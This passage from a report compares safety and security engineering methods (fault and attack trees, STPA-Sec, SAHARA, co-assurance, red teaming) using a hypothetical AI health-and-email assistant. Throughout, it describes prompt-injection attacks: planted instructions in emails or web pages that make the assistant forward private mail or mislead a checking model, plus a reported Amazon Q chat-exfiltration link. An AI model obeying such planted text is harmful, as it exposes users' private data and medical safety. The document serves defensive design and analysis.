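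Qi and colleagues cite technical evidence for Lin and colleagues' warning that training against attacks can make a model less accurate on harmless inputs. In adversarial training, developers train a model on examples of attacks. In randomised smoothing, they add random noise to many copies of an input and combine the model's answers. Both methods make models harder to fool, but the lost accuracy can make them less safe to use. Qi and colleagues also cite research that found a trade-off between resisting attacks and coping with natural changes in the data. Much of this work concerns image classifiers, so it is better evidence for the general premise than for any estimate of how often a language model will refuse a request from a nurse or a security engineer.

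They also describe watermarking as a clash, but it isn't a conflict in the draft IEC sense because the watermark doesn't weaken any security measure. A developer can put a hidden mark in AI-generated text so that others can recognise it. This serves a safety aim when nobody is trying to remove the mark, but it fails at a security aim because an attacker can often paraphrase the text until the mark is gone. The developer can still keep the watermark as long as nobody claims that it stops determined forgers.

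The assistant's main disadvantage compared with a car is that it has no crash sensor. If it gives more detail to anyone who reports an emergency, an attacker can get that detail by inventing one. The operator can look for better evidence outside the conversation, such as proof that an account belongs to a hospital's security team. That would help the security engineer but not a frightened parent with an ordinary account. For the parent, the operator could make sure that the assistant always gives first-aid advice and the number of a poisons centre, which would be of little use to someone planning a poisoning.

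### A login in an emergency

Passwords protect patients' medical records, but they can delay a doctor in an emergency. Asplund and colleagues describe a similar conflict on a ship, with some details disguised. One control made the engines more efficient for a while but less reliable in the long run. Security engineers found that access to it was unprotected and proposed a username and password, with a lockout after repeated failed attempts.

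Safety engineers objected that the crew would need this control in highly stressful situations, when a lockout could put lives at risk. They suggested a physical lock on the door of the room instead, so that the crew would unlock it earlier and under less pressure. But with a door lock, nobody could establish afterwards who had used the control. The engineers compared three options.

| Option | Security: probability of an adverse event | Security: impact | Safety: probability of an adverse event | Safety: impact |
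|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | High | High | Low | Low |
| Require a username and password | Low | Low | High | High |
| Lock the room | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |

Locking the room is better for security than doing nothing and no worse for safety, so the choice was between the lock and the password. The security engineers accepted the lock, even though the password would have reduced the security risk further and provided a record of each user.

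A close counterpart to this conflict appears when an AI system can take actions, but not in a chatbot that anyone can use without logging in. For example, if a parent's assistant has to wait for confirmation before it emails a doctor, the message may sit unsent while the parent looks after the child.

The conflict could be resolved as it was on the ship, by doing the check before an emergency. The user could approve the doctor's address in advance, and code outside the model could then let the assistant send a fixed alert to that address without further confirmation. A stranger who planted an instruction might cause a false alarm but couldn't use this exception to send the user's mail elsewhere.

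### A protective response that an attacker can trigger

An automatic shutdown protects people when a fault occurs, but an attacker who can imitate the fault can shut the system down at will. Some protective responses are also dangerous at the wrong moment. For example, an airbag that goes off during normal driving on a motorway may cause a crash.

Designers can reduce this risk by requiring agreement between independent signals. In Nigam and colleagues' example, the airbag inflates only if both a crash sensor and a gyroscope indicate a crash. An attacker then has to forge both signals to set it off, but only has to suppress one to stop it from inflating in a real crash. If security engineers add more plausibility checks against forged commands, safety engineers have to make sure those checks can't block the airbag when it's needed.

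A safety response can also give an attacker new access. *Safety Graph* (2026) uses a planning program to search for sequences of steps that would end with a reactor rupturing. When the model covered only the computers and the physical plant, the program found no such sequence. It found one after the researchers added what operators do when a pressure sensor fails. The operators' checks bring an engineering workstation online, and the attacker can then reach it. Methods that treat the sensor failure as the end of the attack can't find this route. The paper recommends that operators connect the workstation during safety checks only with extra network controls.

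Security responses can also create safety risks. Menon and Vidalis, in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, note that an organisation under attack may switch a system off and restore a backup. Safety engineers, however, often rely on a system losing its functions gradually, so that the remaining ones can prevent a catastrophe. If a machine is part of a larger system, isolating it for investigation may also leave the rest unsafe.

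The nearest AI equivalent of a shutdown is a refusal. Qi and colleagues report that attackers have used planted prompts to make language models ignore their real tasks or do useless ones. A stranger might put forbidden phrases in an email so that the filter stops the assistant from reading any of the conversation, including a pharmacist's correction. If the operator locks accounts after ten suspected attacks, ten hostile emails might lock out an innocent user. The operator could avoid this by counting only what the user types and setting aside the suspicious message instead of blocking the account.

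### Urgent patches and validated designs

Security staff want to install a patch as soon as possible, but safety engineers first want to know what else it changes, and for a critical system they have to validate the new code as rigorously as the old. Menon and Vidalis note that this applies even to small security updates. Adding an entry to a list of permitted connections changes the software, so somebody should assess the effect and update the safety case.

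A safety manager told Tahara and colleagues that correcting a product after it has shipped is difficult because the company has to pay for new certification tests. This cost gives companies a reason to delay fixes, but delay gives attackers more time to exploit known weaknesses, for example when developers leave their tools unpatched during a project that takes several years.

Engineers can use defence in depth here, with several overlapping protections so that one failure doesn't defeat the whole system. For example, they could postpone a patch to a plant's controller until they have validated it, and restrict network access to the controller in the meantime. The flaw would remain, but fewer people could reach it.

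AI developers face the same conflict, possibly in a worse form. An engineer who patches a valve controller can often show which functions the new code affects, but retraining a language model to resist one attack may change its answers to unrelated questions. If the operator had run three million tests to show that fewer than one answer in a million was dangerous, it would need to run them again on the retrained model.

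A patch outside the model may need much less retesting. Suppose the operator adds a filter that can only replace an answer with a refusal. For the same questions, the filter can't increase the number of wrong doses, so the old upper limit on them still holds. The operator only has to measure how often the filter blocks a good answer, and what happens to parents who don't get one. A filter that can rewrite answers loses this advantage because it could introduce a wrong dose.

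An operator could therefore use a filter as an emergency measure and retrain the model on a normal schedule. The filter may be easier to evade than a retrained model, but it gives the dosing team time to run its tests.

### Safety arguments that help attackers

A good safety argument explains how a system could fail and what prevents it, which is also useful information for attackers. Safety engineers often draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to an accident. Nigam and colleagues give an example in which one event, A, is enough to cause the accident, while the other routes need two events each. They recommend that security engineers start by testing how easily somebody could cause A, and an attacker with a copy of the diagram would probably start there too.

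The two fields also share information differently. Menon and Vidalis explain that safety engineers encourage one another to publish details of accidents and near misses so that everyone can learn from them. Security engineers also share information, but with more restrictions, because details of an unfolding incident can expose other systems with the same weakness.

Safety and security requirements can conflict even in the choice of components. Amorim, Schneider and colleagues note that widely used commercial parts are good for safety because engineers know their flaws and failure rates. But attackers can often study the same parts, and a vulnerability in one product affects every system that contains it.

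Secrecy isn't always good for security, though. *"Security vs. Interoperability" Arguments* (2025) notes that computer security researchers have long held that openness often helps, and that companies may invoke secrecy to hide poor practices or protect commercial interests. A plant's operator can usually publish that it requires two independent signals for a shutdown, but it has less reason to publish the supplier's password procedure.

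Whether an AI operator can safely publish its assurance evidence depends on the kind of evidence. It can publish the dosing questions it uses as tests, the grading rules and the error rate without helping an attacker much. It can also explain that code outside the model holds outgoing mail until the user confirms it, because knowing about the hold doesn't let anyone bypass it. But a list of the exact phrasings that made the assistant obey a planted instruction would help an attacker, at least until the operator has fixed the problem.

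The operator could publish the attacker's assumed access, the number of attempts and the success rate, and show the working attacks only to an independent assessor. Readers would have to rely on the assessor for part of the evidence. That is a loss, but a smaller one than if the operator withheld the whole argument, citing security.

### Monitoring conversations

Monitoring an AI system creates a conflict between safety and security that none of the five industrial cases quite matches. The dosing team needs to read some user conversations to find wrong answers that its tests missed, but an attacker or a dishonest employee can steal any conversation that is stored. A conversation may include a diagnosis, a child's name and a month of email, whereas a reactor's level readings contain no personal information.

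Qi and colleagues include chatbot logs among the confidential information that AI security must protect. They note that the company providing the AI service can be an adversary, since it can read everything on its servers. They also cite a 2024 demonstration in which a planted instruction made Amazon's business assistant, Q, produce a link that would send the user's chat history to the attacker's server if clicked.

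Security staff need logs as well, so this isn't simply a dispute between the two teams. Without logs, they may be unable to trace a planted instruction that arrived three weeks before the theft. The ship's engineers had a small version of this problem when they chose the physical lock and lost the record of who had used the engine control.

The operator can reduce the conflict by checking doses automatically during a conversation and storing only the result, unless the check finds a problem. It could keep a separate record of when the assistant sent mail and to whom, without the text. The automatic check would still miss some dosing errors, and the operator would have deleted the conversations that contained them. Deciding how many private conversations to keep to find those errors requires a value judgment as well as engineering.

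### Does safety always win?

The quickest way to settle a conflict is a precedence rule, which decides in advance which requirement gives way. Asplund and colleagues argue against the rule that safety always takes precedence, which is attractive because a life is worth more than a stolen car or mailbox. If safety responses can override security, attackers have a reason to endanger people to get what they want. For example, an intruder might set off a fire alarm to open a door or, worse, start a real fire.

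The usual way of calculating risk can hide this incentive, because it treats the likelihood of a failure as independent of its consequences. Menon and Vidalis point out that this doesn't hold for attacks, since an attacker with more to gain from the consequences will try harder.

The rule would fail for the assistant too. If the operator let it skip every confirmation when a message reports danger to a child, a stranger could obtain the user's last month of mail without confirmation by writing that the user's daughter has been poisoned and a clinic urgently needs it.

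Putting security ahead of safety can be just as bad. After the attacks of September 2001, airlines reinforced their cockpit doors. The Conversation's *Germanwings flight 4U9525* explains that a crew member can request entry on a keypad, but the pilot inside has to confirm it. According to French investigators, the co-pilot of this flight deliberately kept the captain out and crashed the aircraft in the Alps in 2015. The door worked as intended, but its designers had planned for an attacker outside the cockpit.

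The article proposes a door that could override its lock if, for example, a heart monitor showed that the pilot inside was dying. That might help after a heart attack, but it would not have opened the door on this flight, where the co-pilot was conscious and acting deliberately. A hijacker might also be able to fake the signal.

PERA's training module has a more modest rule, that an improvement in security must not make safety worse. This would have ruled out the password on the ship but allowed the lock on the room. But it can be hard to decide what makes safety worse. Message authentication that delays a reactor's shut-off by a few milliseconds slightly weakens the protection against accidents, but it may also prevent an attacker from disabling the shut-off. The rule is sensible only if engineers count the accidents that attackers could cause, which means weighing one danger against another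 instead of simply putting safety first.

### Trade-offs and redesign

A trade-off analysis compares the effects of each option on both properties. *Safety-Aware Zero Trust Enforcement for IoT and Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) does this for a system that restricts a device's access when it suspects an attack. The system first excludes inadmissible responses. It then weighs four costs of each remaining response, which amounts to looking for the lowest value of

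J = a · R_cyb + b · C_op + c · R_resp + d · C_sw

R_cyb is the cyber risk that remains after the response, C_op is the loss of operations that aren't critical to safety, R_resp is the physical risk that the response itself creates, and C_sw is the non-physical cost of switching and recovery. The weights a, b, c and d express the operator's priorities. Counting R_resp separately is useful because a security team might otherwise assume that isolating a device is safe.

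Suppose a pump controller may have been compromised, and the operator considers only the remaining cyber risk (R_cyb) and the physical risk from the response (R_resp). Leaving the controller connected scores 7 for R_cyb and 0 for R_resp. Limiting its commands scores 3 and 2, and disconnecting it scores 1 and 8. With equal weights, the totals are 7, 5 and 9, so the operator should limit its commands. If the operator gives cyber risk four times the weight, the totals become 28, 14 and 12, and disconnecting the controller is best. The formula makes the operator's priorities explicit but can't determine what they should be. It also needs scores that engineers can meaningfully add, and Braband's criticism of the IEC draft suggests these are hard to get.

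Engineers can sometimes discard options without choosing any weights. *Bayesian and Multi-Objective Decision Support for Incident Mitigation in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) looks for combinations of countermeasures that are Pareto-optimal across exposure to attack, impact and availability, meaning that no other combination is better on one of these without being worse on another. On the ship, this kind of comparison eliminates doing nothing, but the engineers still have to choose between the password and the lock.

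Another approach is to limit how much one property may be weakened to protect the other. On a small industrial controller, security checks often run only when no higher-priority task needs the processor, so on a busy processor they may never run. Banerjee and Hasan (2026), in *REPOSE*, study control systems that can safely miss deadlines up to a fixed limit, and use that slack for security. With the processor 80% busy, they measured a feasibility overhead of 0.06%, compared with 29% for systems that may not miss any deadline. An AI operator could do something similar by letting the security team tighten a filter as long as it blocks no more than, say, one in 200 ordinary dosing questions. The dosing team would set that limit and measure the share of questions blocked.

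Redesigning the system is often better than giving one requirement precedence or trading one off against the other, because it can remove the cause of the conflict. The pre-approved address for the doctor removes most of the conflict over outgoing mail. If a redesign leaves some risk to safety or security, engineers can add another layer of protection against it. Asplund and colleagues describe safety engineers who replaced a cable with a wireless link because the cabling weakened a fuel tank. The link might have leaked data, but security engineers accepted it because the data was encrypted.

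Such solutions are easier to find before the design is fixed. In *From Bouncing Break-ins to Frictional Firewalls*, Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues warn that separate safety and security analyses of a car can produce requirements that are impossible to satisfy together. This is a reason for regular contact between the teams, but the ship's engineers found their solution because each group knew its own subject well enough to object to the other's proposal. One of the Japanese companies in Tahara and colleagues' study similarly preferred to keep the two operations separate while making sure that they could consult each other.

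## Attempts to engineer safety and security together

The argument for one process assumes that separate processes leave gaps. For example, an attacker could plant an instruction that changes a dose, and neither team would be looking for it. A joint process might catch it, but only if joint methods work in practice. Engineers of cars, railways and chemical plants have worked for years on such methods, called co-engineering, which means doing safety and security work jointly or with planned exchanges between the two. They have published many methods, but much less evidence that these find more problems than two competent teams working separately would.

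### Three designs

The designs differ in how much of the analysis safety and security specialists share.

- In a unified analysis, one team uses one method to look for accidents and attacks together. Pharmacists and security specialists would go through the health and email assistant function by function and ask how each could do harm, for whatever reason.
- In an extended analysis, one discipline keeps its own method and adds questions from the other. The dosing team would keep its list of dangerous errors and ask whether somebody could cause each one on purpose. It would have no reason to consider stolen mail.
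- In a coordinated design, each discipline does its own analysis and the teams exchange results at planned points. The dosing team would hand over its list of dangerous errors, and the security team would report which of them an attacker could cause.

Lisova, Šljivo and Čaušević, in *Safety and Security Co-Analyses*, reviewed 33 publications from 2012 to 2017 on analysing safety and security in the early stages of development. Every extended analysis they found aimed for a safe system and added security to the safety analysis. They found none in which a security team used safety analysis to make a system more secure.

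### SAHARA

SAHARA (Security-Aware Hazard and Risk Analysis) extends hazard analysis for cars to cover security threats. Safety engineers first carry out the usual hazard analysis under ISO 26262. A separate security analysis then identifies threats using STRIDE, a set of six prompts that Microsoft researchers developed. The engineers assign each threat a security level, using a rating method modelled on the automotive safety integrity levels.

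The prompts would work for the assistant too.

| STRIDE prompt | A question it might lead to |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Could a stranger's email pass for one from the user's pharmacist? |
| Tampering | Could somebody alter the reference work in which the assistant looks up doses? |
| Repudiation | Could a user deny having approved a message, with no record to settle the matter? |
| Information disclosure | Could a planted instruction make the assistant forward private mail? |
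| Denial of service | Could a hostile email stop the assistant from answering a parent? |
| Elevation of privilege | Could a person who can only send email get the assistant to use the user's permissions? |

A dosing team working alone would probably miss the altered reference work, because its members think of the reference as the way to correct wrong doses. The list also takes little effort to try.

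However, Johnson (2020) notes in *Assuring Safety and Security*, a doctoral thesis on joining the two disciplines, that analysts using STRIDE often record the same threat several times. The mail theft, for example, belongs under both information disclosure and elevation of privilege. Analysts also have no objective way to tell when their list of threats is complete. Johnson and Kelly add that SAHARA's workshops take a lot of time and that the method assumes everyone in the room is competent for the task.

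Because SAHARA is meant to make cars safe, its users still need another analysis for security problems that cause no physical harm. Lisova and colleagues point out that companies with such problems do part of the security work twice.

### STPA-Sec

In 2013, William Young and Nancy Leveson proposed STPA-Sec, a unified analysis of safety and security based on Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). STPA is a safety method that treats accidents as failures of control. A part can work as designed and still contribute to an accident if it receives the wrong command, or the right command too late.

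The team first agrees on which losses to prevent. It then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, through which actions and with what feedback. For every control action, the team asks how a loss could follow if the action is missing, unwanted, badly timed or out of order. Finally, it looks for ways these faults could arise, including an attacker inserting a false command.

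For the assistant, one control action is "send this message". The team would ask what happens if the assistant sends a message that the user has not approved. They could ask this without thinking of a thief, because a misunderstood request leads to the same unwanted action. The hold on outgoing mail would deal with both causes. STPA-Sec also suits the wrong-dose case, which can occur when nothing has broken.

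The method did less well when Schmittner, Ma and Puschner tried it on a car. Johnson and Kelly report that the three researchers found it most useful at the concept stage and insufficient on its own for joint assurance. According to Lisova and colleagues, the instructions for finding deliberate causes were not clear enough, and the diagram of controls needed extra elements that matter for security. Schmittner and his co-authors proposed changes to both.

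The original version of STPA-Sec also focuses on integrity and availability, not confidentiality. A dishonest employee could copy stored conversations without any control action in the diagram going wrong, so the team could easily overlook the theft. This is a serious omission for an assistant that reads diagnoses and private mail.

Young and Leveson argued that "the physical (or proximate) cause of a disruption does not really matter" as long as the system can control its effects. That is a good reason to build the hold on outgoing mail without first listing every possible attack. Johnson objects that the cause sometimes matters. The operator has to plan differently for a user who will rephrase a request the assistant misunderstood than for a thief who will send a better instruction after one fails.

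### A fault tree with an attacker in it

Combined attack and fault trees are the most common joint models. A fault tree starts with an accident at the top and works down to the events that could cause it. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen to cause the one above, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. Engineers give a probability to each event at the bottom, called a leaf. Bell Labs introduced fault trees in 1961 to study a ballistic missile. Attack trees, which appeared in the 1990s, have the same form, with an attacker's goal at the top and single steps as leaves.

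The simplest combined method attaches an attack tree to a leaf of a fault tree. If the leaf is "shut-off fails", for example, the tree can then include both a worn valve and someone rewriting the shut-off's software as possible causes. Other methods mix failures and attack steps anywhere in the tree.

Suppose that a chemical process gets out of control once every ten years, which places a demand on the automatic shut-off. The shut-off fails on one demand in 1,000. The accident needs both events, so they sit under an AND gate and the engineer multiplies:

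0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 accidents a year, or one in 10,000 years

Now suppose that an attacker succeeds once in 100 years. This attacker disables the shut-off and then drives the process out of control, so each success causes an accident:

0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0101 accidents a year, or about one in 99 years

Accidents have become about 100 times as frequent. (All these numbers are only illustrations.)

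An engineer could include the same attacker in the tree and still get a reassuring answer. Suppose the engineer adds the attack to each leaf separately. Demands rise from 0.1 to 0.11 a year. If staff notice and repair a disabled shut-off within a day, one such day in 100 years adds only about 0.000027 to the probability that it fails when needed. The calculation is then:

0.11 × 0.001027 ≈ 0.000113 accidents a year, or about one in 8,850 years

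The attack now seems to increase the accident rate by 13%, although the attacker is no less capable and succeeds just as often. This is an error because multiplying is correct only if a demand is no more likely on the day the shut-off is disabled than on any other day, and the attacker makes both happen together.

Kolb and colleagues assume that all leaves in these trees are statistically independent. An engineer can satisfy this assumption by drawing the attack as one leaf with its own route to the accident, and the tree then gives the right answer. But somebody has to notice that a single attack can both compromise the control system and disable the shut-off. A safety engineer might enter the shut-off's failure rate correctly, and a security engineer might correctly estimate how often somebody breaks into the control system, without either seeing the connection.

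The mistake also affects what the plant buys. A shut-off that is ten times as reliable would reduce the true accident rate by less than 1%, because the attacker disables it anyway. If the two systems were instead separated well enough that an attacker who reached the process controls could disable the shut-off only one time in ten, accidents would fall to about one in 900 years. Tantawy and colleagues included a link of this kind between the two systems in their reactor calculation.

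An AI operator could easily make the same error. Suppose its assistant gives a dangerous dose in one answer out of 1,000, and a second language model that checks the answers misses one dangerous dose in 100. The operator might multiply these figures and claim one undetected dangerous dose in 100,000 answers. But if both models read the same web page, one instruction planted there might mislead both. The two models could also make the same mistake without any attack, because they learned from similar data. Code that checks each dose against a table of maximum doses, and never reads the web page, would be a more independent protection.

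### Where the trees disagree

The two kinds of tree look alike, but their users calculate OR gates differently. Suppose there are two ways to open a valve, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. In a fault tree both things might go wrong, so the probability that at least one does is

0.3 + 0.2 − (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.44

At an OR gate in an attack tree, the attacker is usually assumed to pick the option more likely to succeed, so the gate's probability is the higher of the two. In a fault tree, either event can cause the failure, so the gate combines both probabilities. *The marriage between safety and cybersecurity* (Stoelinga, Kolb and colleagues) surveyed six combinations of attack and fault trees and found that the analysis methods for all six ignored this difference, so the resulting probabilities may be wrong. The paper suggests a combined tree with two kinds of OR gate.

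Even two kinds of gate would not cover every case. An attacker with time to try both ways of opening the valve would succeed with probability 0.44 after all, if the attempts are independent and the first one doesn't raise an alarm. The analyst therefore has to decide in the threat model how many attempts the attacker gets before choosing the formula.

Kolb and colleagues suggest giving joint trees two top events, one for safety and one for security. When an attack tree is placed below a safety accident, the attacker's aim is to cause that accident, but they observe that attackers often provoke a failure as a step towards something else, such as stealing data. For instance, a tree with the assistant's refusal to answer as its only top event would leave out a thief who caused the refusal to distract the user.

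### What the reviews found

Lisova and colleagues selected 33 publications from 13,711 search results. In 26 of these, specialists analyse safety and security in the same activity, and in the other seven they work in parallel and reconcile their results afterwards. Researchers clearly preferred unified methods, but their preference is weak evidence of how well the methods work. The reviewers classified 15 of the publications as testing their method in a case study, 12 as using an example, five as only sketching the idea, and one as reporting an empirical study. Only five of the 33 came from industry.

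A plausible advantage of unified methods is that specialists discover conflicts during the analysis instead of going back and forth to reconcile two finished ones. But the reviewers note that unified methods are generally more complex, may take longer than two separate analyses, and require companies to change more of what they do. The case for unified methods also depends on whether they find hazards and vulnerabilities at least as well as separate ones, a question the reviewers raise but don't answer. They also warn that failed methods may never have been published.

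The review is itself a small example of how hard it is to work across disciplines. Its three authors came from safety, security and formal methods (the mathematical checking of designs). When they independently judged which of 351 papers were relevant, their agreement score was 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They suggest their different backgrounds as a possible cause of the disagreement.

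The surveys of formal models are no more encouraging. Kolb and colleagues found that seven of the 14 kinds of model they reviewed combined attack trees with fault trees, and that none introduced a new way to represent or measure how safety and security affect each other. Only five could express all four relations between the two, from mutual reinforcement to conflict.

Most of the survey's examples were small. Its largest attack-fault tree has 24 gates, and one of its most realistic cases was a medium-sized oil pipeline. Large case studies do exist for safety and security separately. Stoelinga and colleagues reached nearly the same conclusions from ten kinds of model, but the two surveys share several authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be. A system that a 24-gate tree can describe is also much simpler than a general-purpose assistant,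 for which nobody could list every way a conversation might go wrong.

These methods also handle updates poorly. Lisova and colleagues found little attention to the frequent changes that security requires, each of which may affect safety. Johnson found that many methods depend on a single analysis and include no procedure for revising it. This would matter more for the assistant than for a plant, because parents would soon be using a different model from the one analyzed.

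### Whether co-engineering pays

In *Will safety-security co-engineering pay off?*, Urretavizcaya, Martinez and colleagues (2021) examined whether a joint process reduces the total amount of work in two industrial cases, one in space systems and one in medical devices. They collected data from the companies' projects and used a cost model to simulate the effects of adopting various joint practices.

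In the simulations, any of the selected practices improved quality in both cases, but cost rose in one case and fell in the other. These are model predictions, not measurements of projects completed both ways, and the paper says they do not generalise. Still, the differing cost results give a company a reason to estimate its own costs before merging two teams to save money.

A larger European project, AQUAS, tried joint practices with 23 organisations and five industrial applications: air traffic management, medical devices, rail, industrial automation and space. CORDIS's *Aggregated Quality Assurance for Systems*, a report in the EU's database of research results, concludes that the cost of adopting the project's method was "certainly non-zero, but outweighed by the substantial risk reduction offered". The project was assessing its own method, and its conclusion also rests partly on a cost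 model. The method keeps specialists in their own disciplines and brings their analyses together at planned points, so the result does not directly support a fully unified process.

### The case for independent co-assurance

Johnson and Kelly propose independent co-assurance, a coordinated design. They object to isolated teams because such teams discover conflicts late and because safety and security models diverge as a project goes on. Their objections to a unified process are less familiar and concern how companies work as much as the methods themselves.

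One objection is that a merged process tends to simplify security. Safety engineering has been an established discipline for more than 70 years and often takes precedence in safety-critical projects, so companies may apply its techniques to attackers. But safety engineers usually assume a well-meaning operator and unintended failures, and they have a fairly clear idea of harm. In security, what counts as harm depends more on point of view, and it is harder to tell whether a team has met its goal.

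Staffing is also a problem. Security teams are often smaller than safety teams, and people with the right skills are scarce. If every hazard workshop needs a security engineer, the company may have to postpone workshops or send someone unqualified. An AI company may have a different balance of specialists, but a process that needs them all in the same room will still have to wait for the busiest one.

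Security also changes too quickly for a joint analysis to keep up. Johnson and Kelly note that several major patches may arrive before the analysis is finished. One method for assessing a system's architecture typically takes four days, not counting the time needed to act on the results.

The software safety principles that Johnson and Kelly rewrote for security are known as "4+1". Applied to the stolen mail, they would require the following:

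1. The security requirements address what the software contributes to the system's vulnerabilities. One requirement might be that no incoming text can make the assistant send mail without approval.
2. The requirements keep their intent when engineers divide them into smaller ones. A filter, a permission and a confirmation screen may each meet their own specification and still let the mail out between them.
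3. The software satisfies the requirements, and the team has evidence for this.
4. The team finds and deals with vulnerabilities that the software's own behaviour introduces. For example, the confirmation screen might display a reassuring summary that the attacker wrote.

The "+1" is that the team's confidence in all this should be proportional to how much the software contributes to the risk. For example, the operator would need stronger evidence about sending mail than about sorting it into folders.

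A pharmacist who had applied the safety version of these principles to dosing could follow the security team's argument and ask sensible questions about it without having to judge whether the filter worked well.

### What the teams exchange, and when

Johnson turns the proposal into a five-step procedure. The two teams first agree on shared goals, terms and synchronisation points. They may keep different definitions of risk, as long as both understand how the definitions relate. Each team then plans its own work and sets out its own assurance argument. Finally, the teams link items across the two arguments and follow those links whenever something changes.

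Johnson works through the procedure for an insulin pump. If the security team discovered that anyone nearby could send the pump a command by radio, the linked model would connect this vulnerability to the safety team's hazard of too much insulin. The safety engineers would then know which part of their argument to reopen, and could leave the part about worn motors alone.

A discovery of this kind can damage a safety argument in two ways. The risk may be higher than the engineers estimated, because somebody can now cause the overdose on purpose. The estimate may also be less certain, for example because nobody on the safety team is trained to judge how hard the attack is. Johnson says that most technical methods address only the first problem. The framework therefore includes a second argument about confidence, which covers matters such as people's skills and responsibilities and the limits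 of their tools.

The hardest practical question is how often the teams should meet. Favaro, Mazzini and colleagues (2018), in *AQUAS*, compare planned meetings to scheduled machine maintenance. These meetings waste time if a project never has a conflict, but a project that holds too few may discover a conflict so late that it has to redo expensive work. Favaro and colleagues recommend also meeting when particular events occur, just as a machine is repaired when it breaks down between services.

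They give several examples of such events. A new vulnerability may lead the security team to add a control that breaks an assumption about timing. Safety specialists may realise they left something out of their description of the design, so the security team's approval no longer means much. Or a machine vision component may fail to recognise enough dangerous situations, and the extra equipment that engineers add to help it may give attackers a new way in.

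The assistant's operator could schedule an exchange before each release and list the events that require another one immediately, such as a new model, a new permission or a successful planted instruction. A rule like this could have helped OpenAI in 2026, when the people who handled an outage didn't know about the agents' message board, which colleagues had noticed weeks earlier. A meeting scheduled for the end of the project would not have helped them.

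### How far anyone has tested it

Independent co-assurance has not been tested much more rigorously than the methods it would replace. Johnson and Kelly proposed the framework in a 2019 paper and described the outcomes they expected, but they did not report a trial. Johnson followed it with case studies on subjects including medical pumps, railway signalling and the assessment principles of Britain's nuclear regulator.

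In the thesis, Johnson calls this a "partial evaluation" and concludes that the framework has "some utility" for modelling relationships between the two disciplines and for identifying organisational gaps. This does not show that two coordinated teams would miss fewer dangers than a unified one. Johnson also says more work is needed to establish how many synchronisation points a project requires and what information the teams should exchange at each.

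### The reply from the unified side

Defenders of unified methods can answer that teams only exchange what they already know to be relevant. In the chemical plant, the safety team might report the shut-off's failure rate and the security team the frequency of attacks, both on schedule. Neither figure would show that one attacker can both create the need for the shut-off and disable it. People who built the tree together would be more likely to notice this, because they would have to decide where the attack belongs in it. Johnson concedes much of the point, noting that practitioners know a lot about risks within their own discipline and far less about those that cross the boundary.

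Integrating safety and security work may also save effort. Lisova and colleagues expect earlier integration to mean fewer rounds of reconciling conflicting requirements. The car industry's cybersecurity guidebook, SAE J3061, which Favaro and colleagues quote, says that a tightly integrated process needs fewer additional resources because it can share them. But the guidebook says a single team is unlikely to have the skills to do both kinds of work at once, so it also allows separate processes that communicate.

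The objection about skills applies less strongly to a mixed team than to a single generalist. STPA-Sec calls for security, operations and domain experts to work together. Less experienced people may also do better than expected with a simple diagram. Johnson cites an experiment by Meland and colleagues with bowties, which show the causes of an undesirable event on one side and its consequences on the other. Non-experts identified similar risks to experts, though they differed on the remedies. This suggests that a mixed group could look for dangers and specialists could decide how to address them.

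Some unified methods also handle change better than Johnson and Kelly's criticism implies. One of them, FMVEA, lists the ways each component could fail or be attacked. Lisova and colleagues say that its users can keep earlier results and redo the analysis when someone finds a new vulnerability. But FMVEA considers only single causes, so it would miss an attack that needs several steps.

The reply is strongest for dangers that both accidents and attackers can cause, and much weaker for the rest. Pharmacists checking whether the assistant confuses millilitres with milligrams need little help from a security specialist, and they would have little to add to a review of password resets. The operator could hold a joint workshop on planted instructions that change a dose and leave the other two tasks to separate teams.

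An operator could also test whether the joint workshop is worth the time by planting known flaws in a copy of the assistant, including some that take both kinds of knowledge to find. It could then give the copy to a mixed team and to two coordinated teams with the same total hours. Neither Lisova and colleagues nor Kolb and colleagues report such a comparison for any of the methods they reviewed.

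## Red teaming as a single test for both

AI developers often have the same testers look for both kinds of failure through red teaming, which means trying to make a system fail as an opponent would. The operator of the health and email assistant might hire one red team to look for dangerous doses, advice on forging prescriptions and ways to steal mail. The argument for one process depends on such tests serving both purposes. They can when testers send the same request once plainly and once as an attack, but red teaming covers much more than that, and its aim has changed as it moved from one field to another.

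### From war games to forbidden answers

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government with a red team playing the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computers in the 1980s, when its testers imitated attackers to find weaknesses in classified systems.

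A computer-security red team usually has a target, such as a payroll database, and may try any route a real intruder might use, including a phone call to the help desk. It succeeds if it reaches the target.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed similar exercises for AI, mainly for AI-assisted hacking and for inputs designed to fool a model. Microsoft set up its AI red team that year, with much the same focus.

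After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, red teaming usually aimed to make a model produce output it should refuse. Anthropic told participants in an exercise published that year to "make the AI behave badly", as Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. Some practitioners interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) said their work centred on harmful content, and one compared it to content moderation. Others, at firms that do red teaming under contract, still described it as simulating an adversary to find technical risks.

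A tester who gets the assistant to explain prescription forgery has therefore succeeded by the newer standard but not by the older one, because the tester has gained no access to the user's mail. Neither standard fits a case where the assistant gives a parent the wrong painkiller dose, since the parent isn't an opponent and the assistant is supposed to answer.

### Two proposals

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teaming should be treated as a specialised form of cyber red teaming. They point to a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning a system or exploiting its ordinary software.

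- Attackers take the easiest way in, whether it leads through the model or through ordinary software. A team that tests only one of these doesn't imitate them properly.
- Cyber red teams already have much of what AI red teams lack, including agreed rules of engagement, threat models based on real adversaries, procedures for disclosure and well-maintained tools.
- Cyber red teaming has adapted to new technology before, such as cloud services and internet-connected devices.
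- Cyber red teams have to learn about AI anyway, because the systems they test increasingly contain it, and its failures can be hard to predict, explain or patch.

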